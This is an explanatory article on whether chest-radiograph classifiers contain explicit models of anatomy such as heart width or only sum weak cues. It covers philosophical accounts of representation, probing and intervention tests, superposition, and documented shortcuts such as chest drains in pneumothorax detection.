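# Explicit and implicit models in neural networks that read radiographs

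## How a neural network reads a radiograph

A radiograph is a still X-ray image, such as a chest or knee film. Neural networks that read radiographs are programs with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights, which developers tune on labelled images until the programs label new ones well. Most of the research concerns chest films. The most familiar kind of network, the classifier, takes an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Classifiers have matched or beaten radiologists on some narrow tests since 2017, but it is less clear how they do it. A high score for an enlarged heart could come from something inside the network that represents the heart and its size. It could also come from many small responses to the image that add up to the right answer, even though none of them represents anything a radiologist would name.

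### What a chest film shows

Air lets most of an X-ray beam through, so the lungs come out dark. Bone and metal stop much of it and come out white, and the heart, blood vessels and fluid fall in between. The heart appears as a pale shape between two dark lungs, with the ribs crossing both. The pleura, a thin double membrane around each lung, shows up mainly when air or fluid gets between its layers. Doctors also order chest films to check the position of pacemakers, central lines and tubes, as *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) notes. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports such devices in 56.4% of its training studies, where a study is one examination with one or more films.

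Four conditions recur in the research. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Pleural effusion is fluid in the same space. Pneumonia is an infection of the lung.

Pneumonia differs from the other three, which are findings, meaning visible signs on the image. Doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from symptoms, laboratory tests and a physical examination. In *PadChest*, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) kept findings and diagnoses apart for this reason, and doubted that any program could match doctors on diagnoses from the film alone. Radiologists working only from the film do not agree well about pneumonia. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) had four radiologists label 420 films for pneumonia and scored each against the others. The radiologists' average F1 score (a combined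 measure of missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) was 0.387, and the network's was 0.435. The claim that the network exceeded radiologists was based on this difference, although both scores are low.

Even cardiomegaly takes some context to recognize. Radiologists commonly divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest, and consider the heart enlarged if the ratio is above about one half. One report that Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) reproduce in *ChestX-ray8* gives the ratio as 17/30, or 0.57. But the heart's apparent width also depends on how the technician took the film. If the beam enters from the front, as it usually does when a patient cannot stand, the heart is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Bustos and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on few such films may label a normal heart as enlarged.

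### From pixels to a probability

CheXNet, the classifier that Rajpurkar and colleagues built, is old but typical. A chest film is usually about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels. The developers shrink it to 224 by 224, so each remaining pixel stands for roughly 120 of the originals. The network's first layer multiplies small neighbourhoods of this grid of brightness values by learned weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are that layer's activations, and they are the input to the next of CheXNet's 121 layers.

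Near the end, the activations form a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly one learned feature responds at each coarse position on the film. Averaging over positions leaves one number per feature. Together these numbers make up the final feature vector, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, the best of the networks that Wang and colleagues tried. Each label has its own weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$, and the last step is a weighted sum of the features $f_k$, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

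$$z = b + \sum_k w_k f_k, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose there are only three features, with values 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, weights 0.9, −0.8 and 0.3, and a constant of −0.5. Then $z$ is 1.2 and the predicted probability is about 0.77. In the 14-label version of CheXNet, all the labels use the same feature vector but different weights. At the last step, "cardiomegaly" is therefore only a list of weights, and the arithmetic does not require any single feature to represent the heart.

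During training, the developers compute a loss for each image, $-[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the label, and $y$ is 1 if the image carries the label and 0 if it does not. With $p$ at 0.77, the loss is about 0.26 when the label is present and about 1.5 when it is absent. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of images. The loss depends only on the label and the probability, so training does not require the network to model anatomy. Any cue that predicts the label will lower the loss, including a shortcut such as the chest drain that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. *Nuances of Interpreting X-ray Analysis by Deep Learning* (Valsson and Arandjelović, 2022) discusses this example.

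CheXNet's training started with weights from a network trained on ordinary photographs, so many of its features began as features for recognizing animals and household objects. The developers also mirrored some of the training radiographs at random, which put the heart on the wrong side of the chest, but kept the labels the same. A network trained this way can do well without distinguishing a patient's left from right.

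CheXNet is a convolutional network. Each layer applies the same small filters across the whole image, so an early activation depends on only a small area of the film. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector. A 224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Every layer then updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, a step called attention. One extra vector gathers information from the patches, and a weighted sum of its final values gives each label's score.

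The difference matters for something like heart size, which involves comparing edges far apart on the film. A transformer can relate the two sides of the chest in its first layer, while a convolutional network needs many layers to do so. But the transformer needs more training data, because it has to learn which patches lie next to which, whereas convolutional networks have the two-dimensional layout of an image built in. Neither design has built-in knowledge of the heart or lungs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the transformer fell a few percentage points behind convolutional networks of similar size after training on a mid-sized photograph collection, and matched or beat them only when trained on 14 million to 300 million images. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026) notes the same weakness on small medical datasets.

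### Where the labels come from

Labelling hundreds of thousands of films by hand would take too long, so most labels come from reports that radiologists had already written. Software searches the text for the names of conditions and then estimates whether the radiologist was affirming them. Wang and colleagues wrote grammatical rules so that "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" would count as three denials. Irvin and colleagues' program sorts mentions into positive, negative and uncertain. It labels "heart size is stable" as uncertain because an enlarged heart can also be stable.

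Four public datasets supply most of the training and test images.

| Dataset | Source hospital | Images | Patients | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | 30,805 | 14, text-mined |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 | 65,240 | 14, text-mined |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 377,110 | 65,379 | 14, text-mined |
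| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | 160,868 | about 67,000 | 174 findings and 19 diagnoses; physicians labelled 27% of reports, software the rest |

The labels contain errors. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes a lymphoma patient whose radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but whose radiograph was still labelled positive for pneumonia. Two radiologists checked a sample of labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert for the paper and disagreed with a substantial share of them. Labels can also be uncertain. The CheXpert training data has 4,576 studies labelled positive for pneumonia and more than three times as many, 15,658, labelled uncertain, so anyone training a classifier has to decide how to handle the uncertain ones.

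A text-mined label records what a radiologist chose to write about a patient, often with the medical history and earlier films available. Some labels therefore reflect information that is not in the image, so even a network that measured every heart perfectly would disagree with some of the cardiomegaly labels.

### How researchers score a classifier

The usual measure of performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if a network scores three films with cardiomegaly at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without it at 0.5 and 0.2, the positive film scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs. The exception is the pair scored 0.4 and 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

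The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the patients. If all five scores are divided by ten, it is still 0.83, though the classifier now gives every patient less than a one in ten chance of disease. The AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold above which a clinic should act. Valsson and Arandjelović compared two versions of a network with nearly equal average AUROCs, 0.800 and 0.806. The second caught 75.1% of positive cases, compared with 72.6% for the first, but correctly cleared only 71.8% of negative cases, compared with 74.1%. They conclude that the two versions differ clinically. A clinic would notice the difference, though some of it may come from where each threshold was set, since lowering a threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms.

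A classifier is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of the disease. Among films with a predicted probability of 0.8, for example, about eight in ten should be positive. A classifier can rank films well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.905 for cardiomegaly on PadChest, but the predictions were overconfident. Calibration is harder to maintain when a classifier is moved between hospitals, because the frequency of a label varies widely. Cardiomegaly is positive in about 2.5% of the images in ChestX-ray14, 12% of the CheXpert training studies and 17% of the studies in MIMIC-CXR.

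Classifiers therefore need external validation, which means testing on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of the four datasets in turn and tested them on the other three. Performance fell substantially, with pronounced drops in F1 score. It is hard to attribute such a fall to one cause, because the scanners, patients and labelling software all differ between datasets. A classifier can score lower simply because the test labels follow a convention that was absent from its training data.

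### Classifiers, encoders and report writers

Besides classifiers, image encoders and report-writing systems now read radiographs. Developers train an image encoder on a large collection of images, often with accompanying text, to produce a useful feature vector rather than a particular diagnosis. Someone else can then attach a small classifier to that vector, as Pedersen and colleagues did with MedCLIP, an encoder trained to match chest films with medical text. Report-writing systems join an image encoder to a language model, which drafts the findings in prose.

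Fixed-list classifiers are in clinical use. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes Harrison.ai's current products as models that identify a predefined set of findings. The company's report writer, trained on about 6.5 million studies, is not cleared for clinical use in any country. This is the company's account of its own products and does not establish what other vendors sell. Research continues on all three kinds of system. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) presents a classifier that uses the patient's vital signs as well as the radiograph, and *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) names three Chinese hospitals as prospective centres for an interpretation system that runs on DeepSeek, a family of language models.

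Some of the evidence about how these networks work internally comes from networks that write reports, and it applies only in part to classifiers. Results about the image encoder carry over best, because a classifier has a similar component. Results about the finished text are less reliable, because a language model can produce a plausible sentence about a chest from its knowledge of how such reports usually read. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes this problem. An image-only classifier has no text to rely on, although it can still favour labels that were common in training.

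### Same answers by different routes

Two classifiers for cardiomegaly could give identical scores on every film but compute them differently. In the first, one activation tracks the width of the heart and another the width of the chest. A later layer computes the ratio of heart width to chest width, and the score rises as the ratio passes one half. The second has no activation that tracks a width. Its score is a weighted sum of thousands of weak responses to features such as the brightness beside the spine, the curve of a shadow above the diaphragm, the texture of the vessels or a pacemaker wire. Because their scores are identical, the two classifiers have the same AUROC and calibration, and external validation cannot distinguish them.

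Yet a radiologist who doubted the first network's answer could, in principle, find the heart width it used and check that against the film with a ruler. The second network has no such width to find. The first contains an explicit model of the heart and chest, while in the second the information is only implicit, spread over responses that mean little individually. A real classifier may resemble either network, or it may resemble one when assessing the heart and the other when looking for pneumonia. Which is it, and how much should that matter to a doctor who has to use its score to treat a patient?

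## Theory: what would count as an explicit model

To distinguish a classifier that measures the heart from one that adds up weak clues, researchers first need to know what measuring would look like inside a network. Philosophers have argued about the same problem since the 1980s, asking when a chess program, calculator or brain contains a piece of information and when it only behaves as if it did. They disagree, and they use "implicit" to mean several different things, but their arguments supply most of what researchers need to design a test.

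### Explicit, implicit and tacit

*Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) describes three kinds of representation that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished in 1982. An explicit representation is a physical item in a system, such as an entry in a table, that the system can interpret and use. An implicit representation follows logically from explicit ones. A program that stores "this patient has a pacemaker" and "pacemakers contain metal" implicitly represents that the patient has metal in the chest, even if it never derives this. A tacit representation is part of the system's machinery. A pocket calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up a rule, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to arithmetic.

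Even the calculator explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results. A classifier's weights resemble the calculator's circuits, so their contribution is tacit. Its activations are interim results, and an activation that tracked the width of the heart could be explicit even if the network contained no rule for finding hearts.

Some computer scientists instead distinguish implicit from explicit knowledge by where it is stored. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) calls knowledge implicit if it exists only in a model's parameters or activations, and explicit if it is in a separate medium that people can read, cite and revise. This definition suits a paper about passing knowledge from one AI system to another, but for radiographs it would settle the question by definition, because a network would count as implicit whether or not it measured hearts.

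Dennett had also reported a chess programmer's remark that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The behaviour was predictable, but nothing in the program amounted to such a goal. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks where the information could be if the program never represents it. Some information lies in the order of operations. Suppose a fault-finding program checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, though it has not recorded this. Other information lies in rules that a program executes without representing them, much as a rubber band stretches without representing a rule about stretching. Information can also lie partly in the environment. Directions that count turns and use a parked car as a landmark will get a driver to a house without stating where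 the house is, provided the car has not moved.

If the technicians at one hospital centre every patient in the same way, a classifier could detect cardiomegaly well by comparing the brightness at a few fixed positions. The technicians' routine would then supply part of the information about where the heart lies, and the classifier would lose that information at a hospital with a different routine.

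Cummins reserves "knowledge" and "belief" for representations that a system can use as premises in reasoning and assess against evidence. A classifier passes each radiograph through its layers once and does neither in any rich sense. Because all such classifiers fall short of his standard, it can't distinguish one from another.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh held that the less computation a system needs to extract information, the more explicit that information is, so "5" is a more explicit way of giving the number five than "the fifth root of 3125". In 1990 he counted information as explicit only if it could be extracted in constant time, meaning that extraction takes no longer in large or complicated cases than in simple ones. Robert Hadley objected that this was too strict, because hardly any sentence of ordinary language would count as explicit. The criterion is too lenient for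 classifiers. CheXNet performs the same number of operations on every radiograph, so everything it computes would count as explicit. Kirsh's idea of degrees of explicitness is more useful than his cut-off, because we can use it to ask how much more computation it takes to recover the width of the heart from a given layer.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) takes up a distinction by the philosopher Martin Davies. A system knows a rule in the strong sense if it represents the rule explicitly, and in the weak sense if its behaviour merely conforms to the rule. Between these is what Davies calls tacit knowledge, which requires a common causal structure inside the system that explains why its behaviour fits the rule in each case. So if a classifier bases every cardiomegaly score on a single internal state for heart width, damage to that state should disturb the scores on all films together.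 If it relies on different clues for different films, the same amount of damage should disturb only some of the scores.

Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a network's model is explicit or implicit. In *Predictive processing, implicit and explicit*, Gładziejewski recalls W. V. Quine's 1970 objection to Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar, that quite different unconscious rules could produce the same sentences. Two classifiers with the same outputs pose the same problem, but researchers can inspect and change a classifier's internal parts.

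### Four tests

Together, these accounts suggest four tests for a concept such as heart width. The tests are a working standard, not an established definition, and some philosophers would reject at least one of them.

The weakest test is whether the concept is decodable, meaning that it can be predicted from the activations alone. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a sense of "representation" that requires only this. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, even if nothing uses that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) states the condition as $I(R,z) > 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the internal state $R$ reduces uncertainty about the feature $z$. But the radiograph itself passes this test before the network processes it, because anyone with a ruler can measure the width of the heart from the pixels.

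A stricter test is whether a simple readout is enough. Usually this means a weighted sum of the activations $a_k$, with weights $v_k$ and a constant $c$ that a researcher fits by training a probe:

$$\text{estimated width} = c + \sum_k v_k a_k$$

The test uses a weighted sum because each layer of a network begins by computing weighted sums, so the next layer can compute in one step whatever this formula recovers. Raw pixels do worse because the heart's borders fall on different pixels in different patients, though on well-centred films a weighted sum of pixel brightness may still give a rough estimate of heart size. A probe's success on a layer is therefore weak evidence of an explicit model unless it clearly beats the same probe on the pixels.

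A linear probe can also decode heart width from a network that doesn't use it to compute its output. Suppose a layer has two activations with values 3 and 1. The cardiomegaly score is their sum, 4, and a probe has found that their difference, 2, tracks the width of the heart. If a researcher changes the activations to 4 and 0, the probe's reading doubles but the score is still 4, because the score depends only on the sum.

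So a further test is whether the network uses the concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt two relevant criteria from earlier work by Harding. Removing the information should make the network worse at its task, and transplanting activations from a different input should be able to make it misrepresent the current one. For example, inserting the activations that encode a large heart while the network processes a film of a small heart should raise the cardiomegaly score. The transplant is more informative because removing almost anything from a network can damage it for unrelated reasons.

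If a network uses information about the heart from one of its internal states, that information must be decodable from the state, since a state that carries no such information cannot pass any on. A weighted sum may not find it, however, because the network could store heart width in a format that its later layers can unpack but that is too complicated for a simple probe.

The most demanding test is whether the parts of the model, and the relations between them, match those of the body. Gładziejewski compares an explicit model to a map, which has separable components that get their meaning from their place in a larger structure, and which is useful to the extent that this structure resembles the terrain. A classifier might use the width of the heart but ignore the width of the chest. Adult chests are similar enough in width that this could give the right label for most patients, and training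 might never lead the network to use chest width as well. It would still mistake a large person's normal heart for an enlarged one. For example, a heart 16.2 cm wide is normal in a chest 34 cm wide, because the ratio of the two widths is 0.48.

Gładziejewski's example of an explicit model has feedback, with the system repeatedly correcting its estimate against the incoming signal. His examples of implicit processing all run in one direction, as do classifiers like CheXNet. Such classifiers may still be able to contain explicit models, because separable parts in a matching structure do not obviously require feedback. Gładziejewski also allows that explicit models may not always involve feedback, and that one-way processing may not always be implicit. A strict reader might still conclude from his examples that no such classifier can contain an explicit model.

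### Measuring the heart, or adding up clues

The cardiothoracic ratio is the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A heart 16.2 cm wide in a chest 30 cm wide gives a ratio of 0.54, above the usual cut-off of 0.5. Suppose a measuring system computes this ratio, a summing system adds up thousands of weak responses, and the two agree on every film in a hospital's archive.

Both systems pass the decodability test. The measuring system also passes the simple-readout test, because its activations contain the widths. The summing system may pass it too. Its responses to the curve of the heart's shadow and the brightness beside the spine tend to rise with heart size, so some weighted sum of them will predict heart width fairly well on ordinary films. An accurate probe would therefore not distinguish the two systems.

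Interventions are a better test than probing, but a crude one could also mislead. In the measuring system, reducing the state for heart width from 16.2 to 14.4 cm lowers the ratio to 0.48, and the system stops reporting cardiomegaly. In the summing system, a researcher could push the activations in the direction that the probe associates with a smaller heart. If that direction overlaps with the weights that produce the score, the score will fall too.

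The systems differ most clearly in how the two widths interact. In the measuring system, raising the chest width to 33 cm while leaving the heart at 16.2 cm lowers the ratio to 0.49. Shrinking both widths by a tenth, to 14.58 and 27 cm, leaves the ratio at 0.54. A researcher can't make either change in the summing system because it has no separate state for chest width.

A network can pass the matching test without dividing. The ratio $h/c$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $h - 0.5c$ is greater than zero (in the example, $16.2 - 15 = 1.2$), so a network could reach the same decision with one weighted sum of the two widths and still have a model of the heart and chest. The network also does not have to represent the cut-off of 0.5 as a fact about hearts, because the cut-off can remain tacit, like the calculator's arithmetic.

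The two systems should also give different outputs on artificially edited films. Suppose someone inserts a strip of ordinary lung, 1.5 cm wide, between the heart and the ribs on each side of the original film. The chest is now 33 cm wide, but the heart and everything close to it look the same. Or suppose the editor keeps the widths of the heart and chest the same, but erases a pacemaker wire and smooths out the enlarged vessels that often accompany heart disease.

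| Film | Heart (cm) | Chest (cm) | Ratio | Measuring system | Summing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.2 | 30 | 0.54 | Enlarged | Enlarged |
| Extra lung on each side | 16.2 | 33 | 0.49 | Normal | Probably still enlarged |
| Wire and vessel changes removed | 16.2 | 30 | 0.54 | Enlarged | Lower score, possibly normal |

The entries for the summing system are hedged because they depend on which responses it adds up. If one response depends on the area of dark lung, the extra strips could lower the score. A summing system with enough responses could match the measuring system on any finite set of altered films, which is Quine's problem again. The editing could also leave traces that affect either system for reasons unrelated to the heart. A series of films with the chest widened by different amounts would be better evidence than a single film, because the ratio predicts the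 width at which the answer should change.

An explicit model can still be wrong. If the X-ray beam enters from the front and enlarges the heart's shadow, the measuring system might measure the shadow accurately and report a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.54 for a patient whose heart is normal. A radiologist could trace the error to the heart width.

### Directions and superposition

The information was easy to locate in both imaginary systems, but real networks usually spread it across many neurons (the units whose outputs are the activations). In this arrangement, called a distributed code, many neurons respond to each concept and each neuron responds to many concepts. A layer of 2,048 neurons can therefore track the heart even if no single neuron does.

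A common hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions. The 2,048 activations for one film are the coordinates of a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. If heart size corresponds to a direction in that space, films with larger hearts lie further along it, and a weighted sum of the activations gives each film's position. A neuron that responds only to the heart is the special case in which the direction runs along an axis.

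*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 post by a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes weak and strong versions of this hypothesis. The weak version, that networks represent many features as directions, has considerable evidence behind it. The strong version is that they represent all or nearly all features this way, which the post describes as much more speculative. Finding many directions does not show that a network contains little else. A probe that finds a direction for cardiomegaly would therefore support the weak version for one concept, but it would not show how much of the network's score comes from something else.

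Directions also let a network store more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Take a layer with only two activations and three features: an enlarged heart, a pleural effusion and a pacemaker. The network can assign them three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\quad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

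The activations are the sum of the directions for whichever features are present. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by the matching direction and adds up the products. If only the heart is enlarged, the heart readout is 1 and the other two are −0.5. Many networks apply a function after each layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. Here, that function gives the correct values, 1 for the heart and 0 for the other two.

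If the patient also has an effusion, the readouts for heart and effusion both fall to 0.5, because the two directions interfere with each other. If all three features are present, the directions cancel and every readout is zero, so the activations are the same as for a film with none of them. Superposition works well when features rarely occur together. Features in chest films often occur together, since heart failure can cause both an enlarged heart and effusions, and some of these patients have pacemakers. A layer with 2,048 dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference is much weaker than in this example, but it still accumulates as more features appear in the same film.

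Whether such a code can be explicit depends on what "separable" means. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) calls an entity explicit if a specific pattern stands for it, and implicit if its presence has to be inferred from the interaction of other patterns. A pattern across 2,048 neurons can meet that definition as long as the same pattern recurs whenever the heart is large. Gładziejewski describes the traditional view that such a code cannot be explicit, because a neural network does not store its representations in separate places and they are only implicit in the strengths of its connections. That view concerns the weights, whereas a direction is a pattern in the activations.

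Interference is the better argument against explicitness. In the two-neuron example, adding one unit of the heart direction also lowers the effusion readout by half a unit, so a researcher cannot change one without disturbing the other. A direction that a probe labels "enlarged heart" might also stand for a mixture, such as the general appearance of films from patients with heart failure. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo this mixing by rewriting activations as combinations of a few learned features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time.

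A distributed code can therefore be explicit, provided that moving along one direction leaves the other concepts roughly unchanged. Researchers have to measure this for each concept, because counting the neurons involved does not settle it. A weighted sum may also miss an explicit feature. In a comment under *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the same researcher notes that a network could represent interpretable features explicitly in a format more complicated than directions. A probe's failure to find heart width is therefore weaker evidence of implicit encoding than it may appear.

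### Explanations, fragments and degrees

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that researchers can extract it. They reason that data inherit regularities from the world, so a network that does well on new images must have developed internal structure that captures some of those regularities. That structure is the explanation. An account of the network is faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. By this standard, "it measures both widths and divides" would be an unfaithful account of the summing system even if it predicted every score correctly.

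The distinction between matching outputs and matching steps is valuable, but the argument does not show that a network has an explicit model. The summing system also does well on new films, and its explanation would be a very long list of responses and weights. Chest drains and pacemaker wires are also among the regularities in hospital data, so a network can learn structure without learning anatomy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorize answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. They also present their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the claim that people can understand what networks learn, as a conjecture.

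In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that networks often track real regularities but that their competence is spread over locally reliable fragments with few unifying principles. A cardiomegaly classifier of this kind might use one set of cues for patients who can stand, another for bedside films and a third for children, with no shared internal state that represents the width of the heart.

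Part of the case for fragments is geometric. A network that replaces negative numbers with zero after each layer divides all possible inputs into regions. Within region $k$, its output is $A_k x + b_k$, where $x$ is the input and $A_k$ and $b_k$ are fixed for that region. Freeborn trained a network with 697 adjustable numbers to reproduce a smooth surface with a peak and a crater. The network's surface looked like the original but consisted of flat pieces joined at their edges.

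This geometry does not by itself show that a network lacks a unified model. A network built from the same components to measure the heart would also consist of flat pieces. In Freeborn's example, all the pieces depend on the same 697 numbers, so they are not independent rules. A network's design also does not determine what it will learn. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017, as Freeborn recounts, that networks able to memorize random labels still generalize well when the labels are real. The hypothesis has to be checked on trained classifiers, for example by testing whether a direction found to track heart width on films of standing patients also tracks it on bedside films.

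Others doubt that the question has a yes-or-no answer. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) places models on a spectrum. An animal at the implicit end has learned only to associate pressing a button with getting food. More explicit models distinguish the steps between the press and the food, so the animal can adapt when one of them changes. Kirsh measures explicitness by the amount of computation, which also leads to a continuum.

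The error of a probe, the effect of an intervention and the interference between two directions are all matters of degree, with no obvious threshold. But they are separate quantities, and a network can be high on one and low on another. One classifier might encode heart width to the nearest millimetre but not use it, while another relies on a rough estimate that probes can barely detect. Averaging these results into a single explicitness score would hide whether the measurement affects the answer, which is what a radiologist most needs to know. A difference of degree between two networks can also lead to opposite answers on the film with extra lung.

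One system can also combine explicit and implicit models. Gładziejewski argues that the brain may use explicit models for some purposes and built-in biases for others. Many cells in the retina, for instance, respond when the light at one point differs from the light around it. This is efficient because neighbouring points usually have similar light levels, but nothing in the retina represents that fact. A classifier could likewise have an explicit model of the heart but rely on diffuse texture to detect pneumonia, so researchers have to apply the four tests to each concept separately.

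## Tests from outside: changed conditions and heat maps

Researchers can learn a lot about a classifier by changing the films it receives and recording its scores, even if it is a commercial product whose activations are secret. Since 2018, such tests have repeatedly exposed classifiers that rely on shortcuts, and heat maps have sometimes shown where on the film the shortcut lay. Outputs alone rarely justify concluding that these classifiers contain no model of the disease, and a good score at a new hospital doesn't justify concluding that a classifier contains one.

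### How a treatment becomes a sign of disease

A chest drain, the tube that lets the trapped air of a pneumothorax escape, appears on a radiograph as a long, bright line. The pneumothorax itself may appear only as a faint line where the edge of the lung has pulled away from the chest wall, and shrinking the image makes this line harder to see.

In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) used 4,758 films, half of them with a pneumothorax. The first row of the table gives their counts for drains. The second row is invented and represents a feature that responds weakly and unreliably to the lung edge early in training.

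| Cue | Present in films with pneumothorax (of 2,379) | Present in films without (of 2,379) | Films classified correctly from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | 1,753 | 266 | 81% |
| Response to lung edge (invented) | 1,400 | 500 | 69% |

The labels do not indicate which cue is the disease and which is the treatment. A network that relies only on the drain does best by predicting 0.87 for films with a drain and 0.23 for the rest, which gives an average loss of 0.47. The lung-edge response alone gives a loss of 0.62, and predicting 0.5 for every film gives 0.69. At first, therefore, the training algorithm can lower the loss more by using the drain. It can lower the loss further by also using the lung edge, because 626 of the films without a drain are positive, but it may not do so reliably if the edge is faint or the labels are noisy.

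A classifier that used only the drain would miss all 626 of these patients. Doctors most need to find these patients, because an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening.

### Pneumothorax with and without drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in a public copy of CheXNet. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, then labelled the drains in the test set. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected the easier group.

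The dataset had no labels for drains, so someone found the problem only by looking at the films. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the general point that the groups in which a classifier fails do not always match the metadata developers have. Splitting the results by age and sex, for example, might not have revealed the problem.

The two AUROCs alone do not prove that the network used the drain, because untreated pneumothoraces might be smaller and harder to see. Counts from Li and colleagues make this less likely, since drains appear in 77% of the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces in their collection and 71% of the largest quarter.

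Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested the effect of drains more directly. They labelled drains on 3,062 films of patients lying down, including the 2,302 without a pneumothorax. The AUROC of two prototype networks rose as drains became more common among the positive films and fell as they became more common among the negative ones. The fall is more informative, because the size of a pneumothorax cannot explain errors on patients without one.

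They also tried to fix this by outlining the displaced lung edge on training films and training the network to locate the pneumothorax as well as report it. The first prototype had outlines for 47% of its positive training films, and its AUROC for pneumothorax on one side was 0.601 without a drain and 0.767 with one. The second had outlines for all of its positive films, and its AUROCs were 0.831 and 0.892. The gap between films with and without a drain shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, but the outlines may not explain all of that change, because the second prototype also trained on films from more hospitals, including the one that supplied the test films.

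Later studies have confirmed the drain effect. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet did poorly on pneumothoraces of every size without drains, and notably better as the share with drains rose. Pedersen and colleagues, who probed the effect layer by layer, cite an earlier study that found it on CheXpert as well. The effect can also look like sex bias. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports a significant difference between men and women in pneumothorax detection on CheXpert, which was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the data for drains.

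Li and colleagues tested eight newer networks, all large pretrained encoders, and concluded that these too use drains as a shortcut for classification. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still uses drains as its test case, with training data built so that 75% of the positive films contain one.

### Recognizing the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had earlier found a shortcut that was harder to see than a drain because it was spread over the whole film. They trained copies of CheXNet to detect pneumonia on films from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, then tested the copies on new films from both sources and on films from Indiana. The table gives the AUROCs.

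| Training films | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals, because the label was much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%). In most pairs of a positive and a negative film from the pooled test, the positive film comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH, so recognizing the hospital is usually enough to rank them correctly. Ranking the films by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

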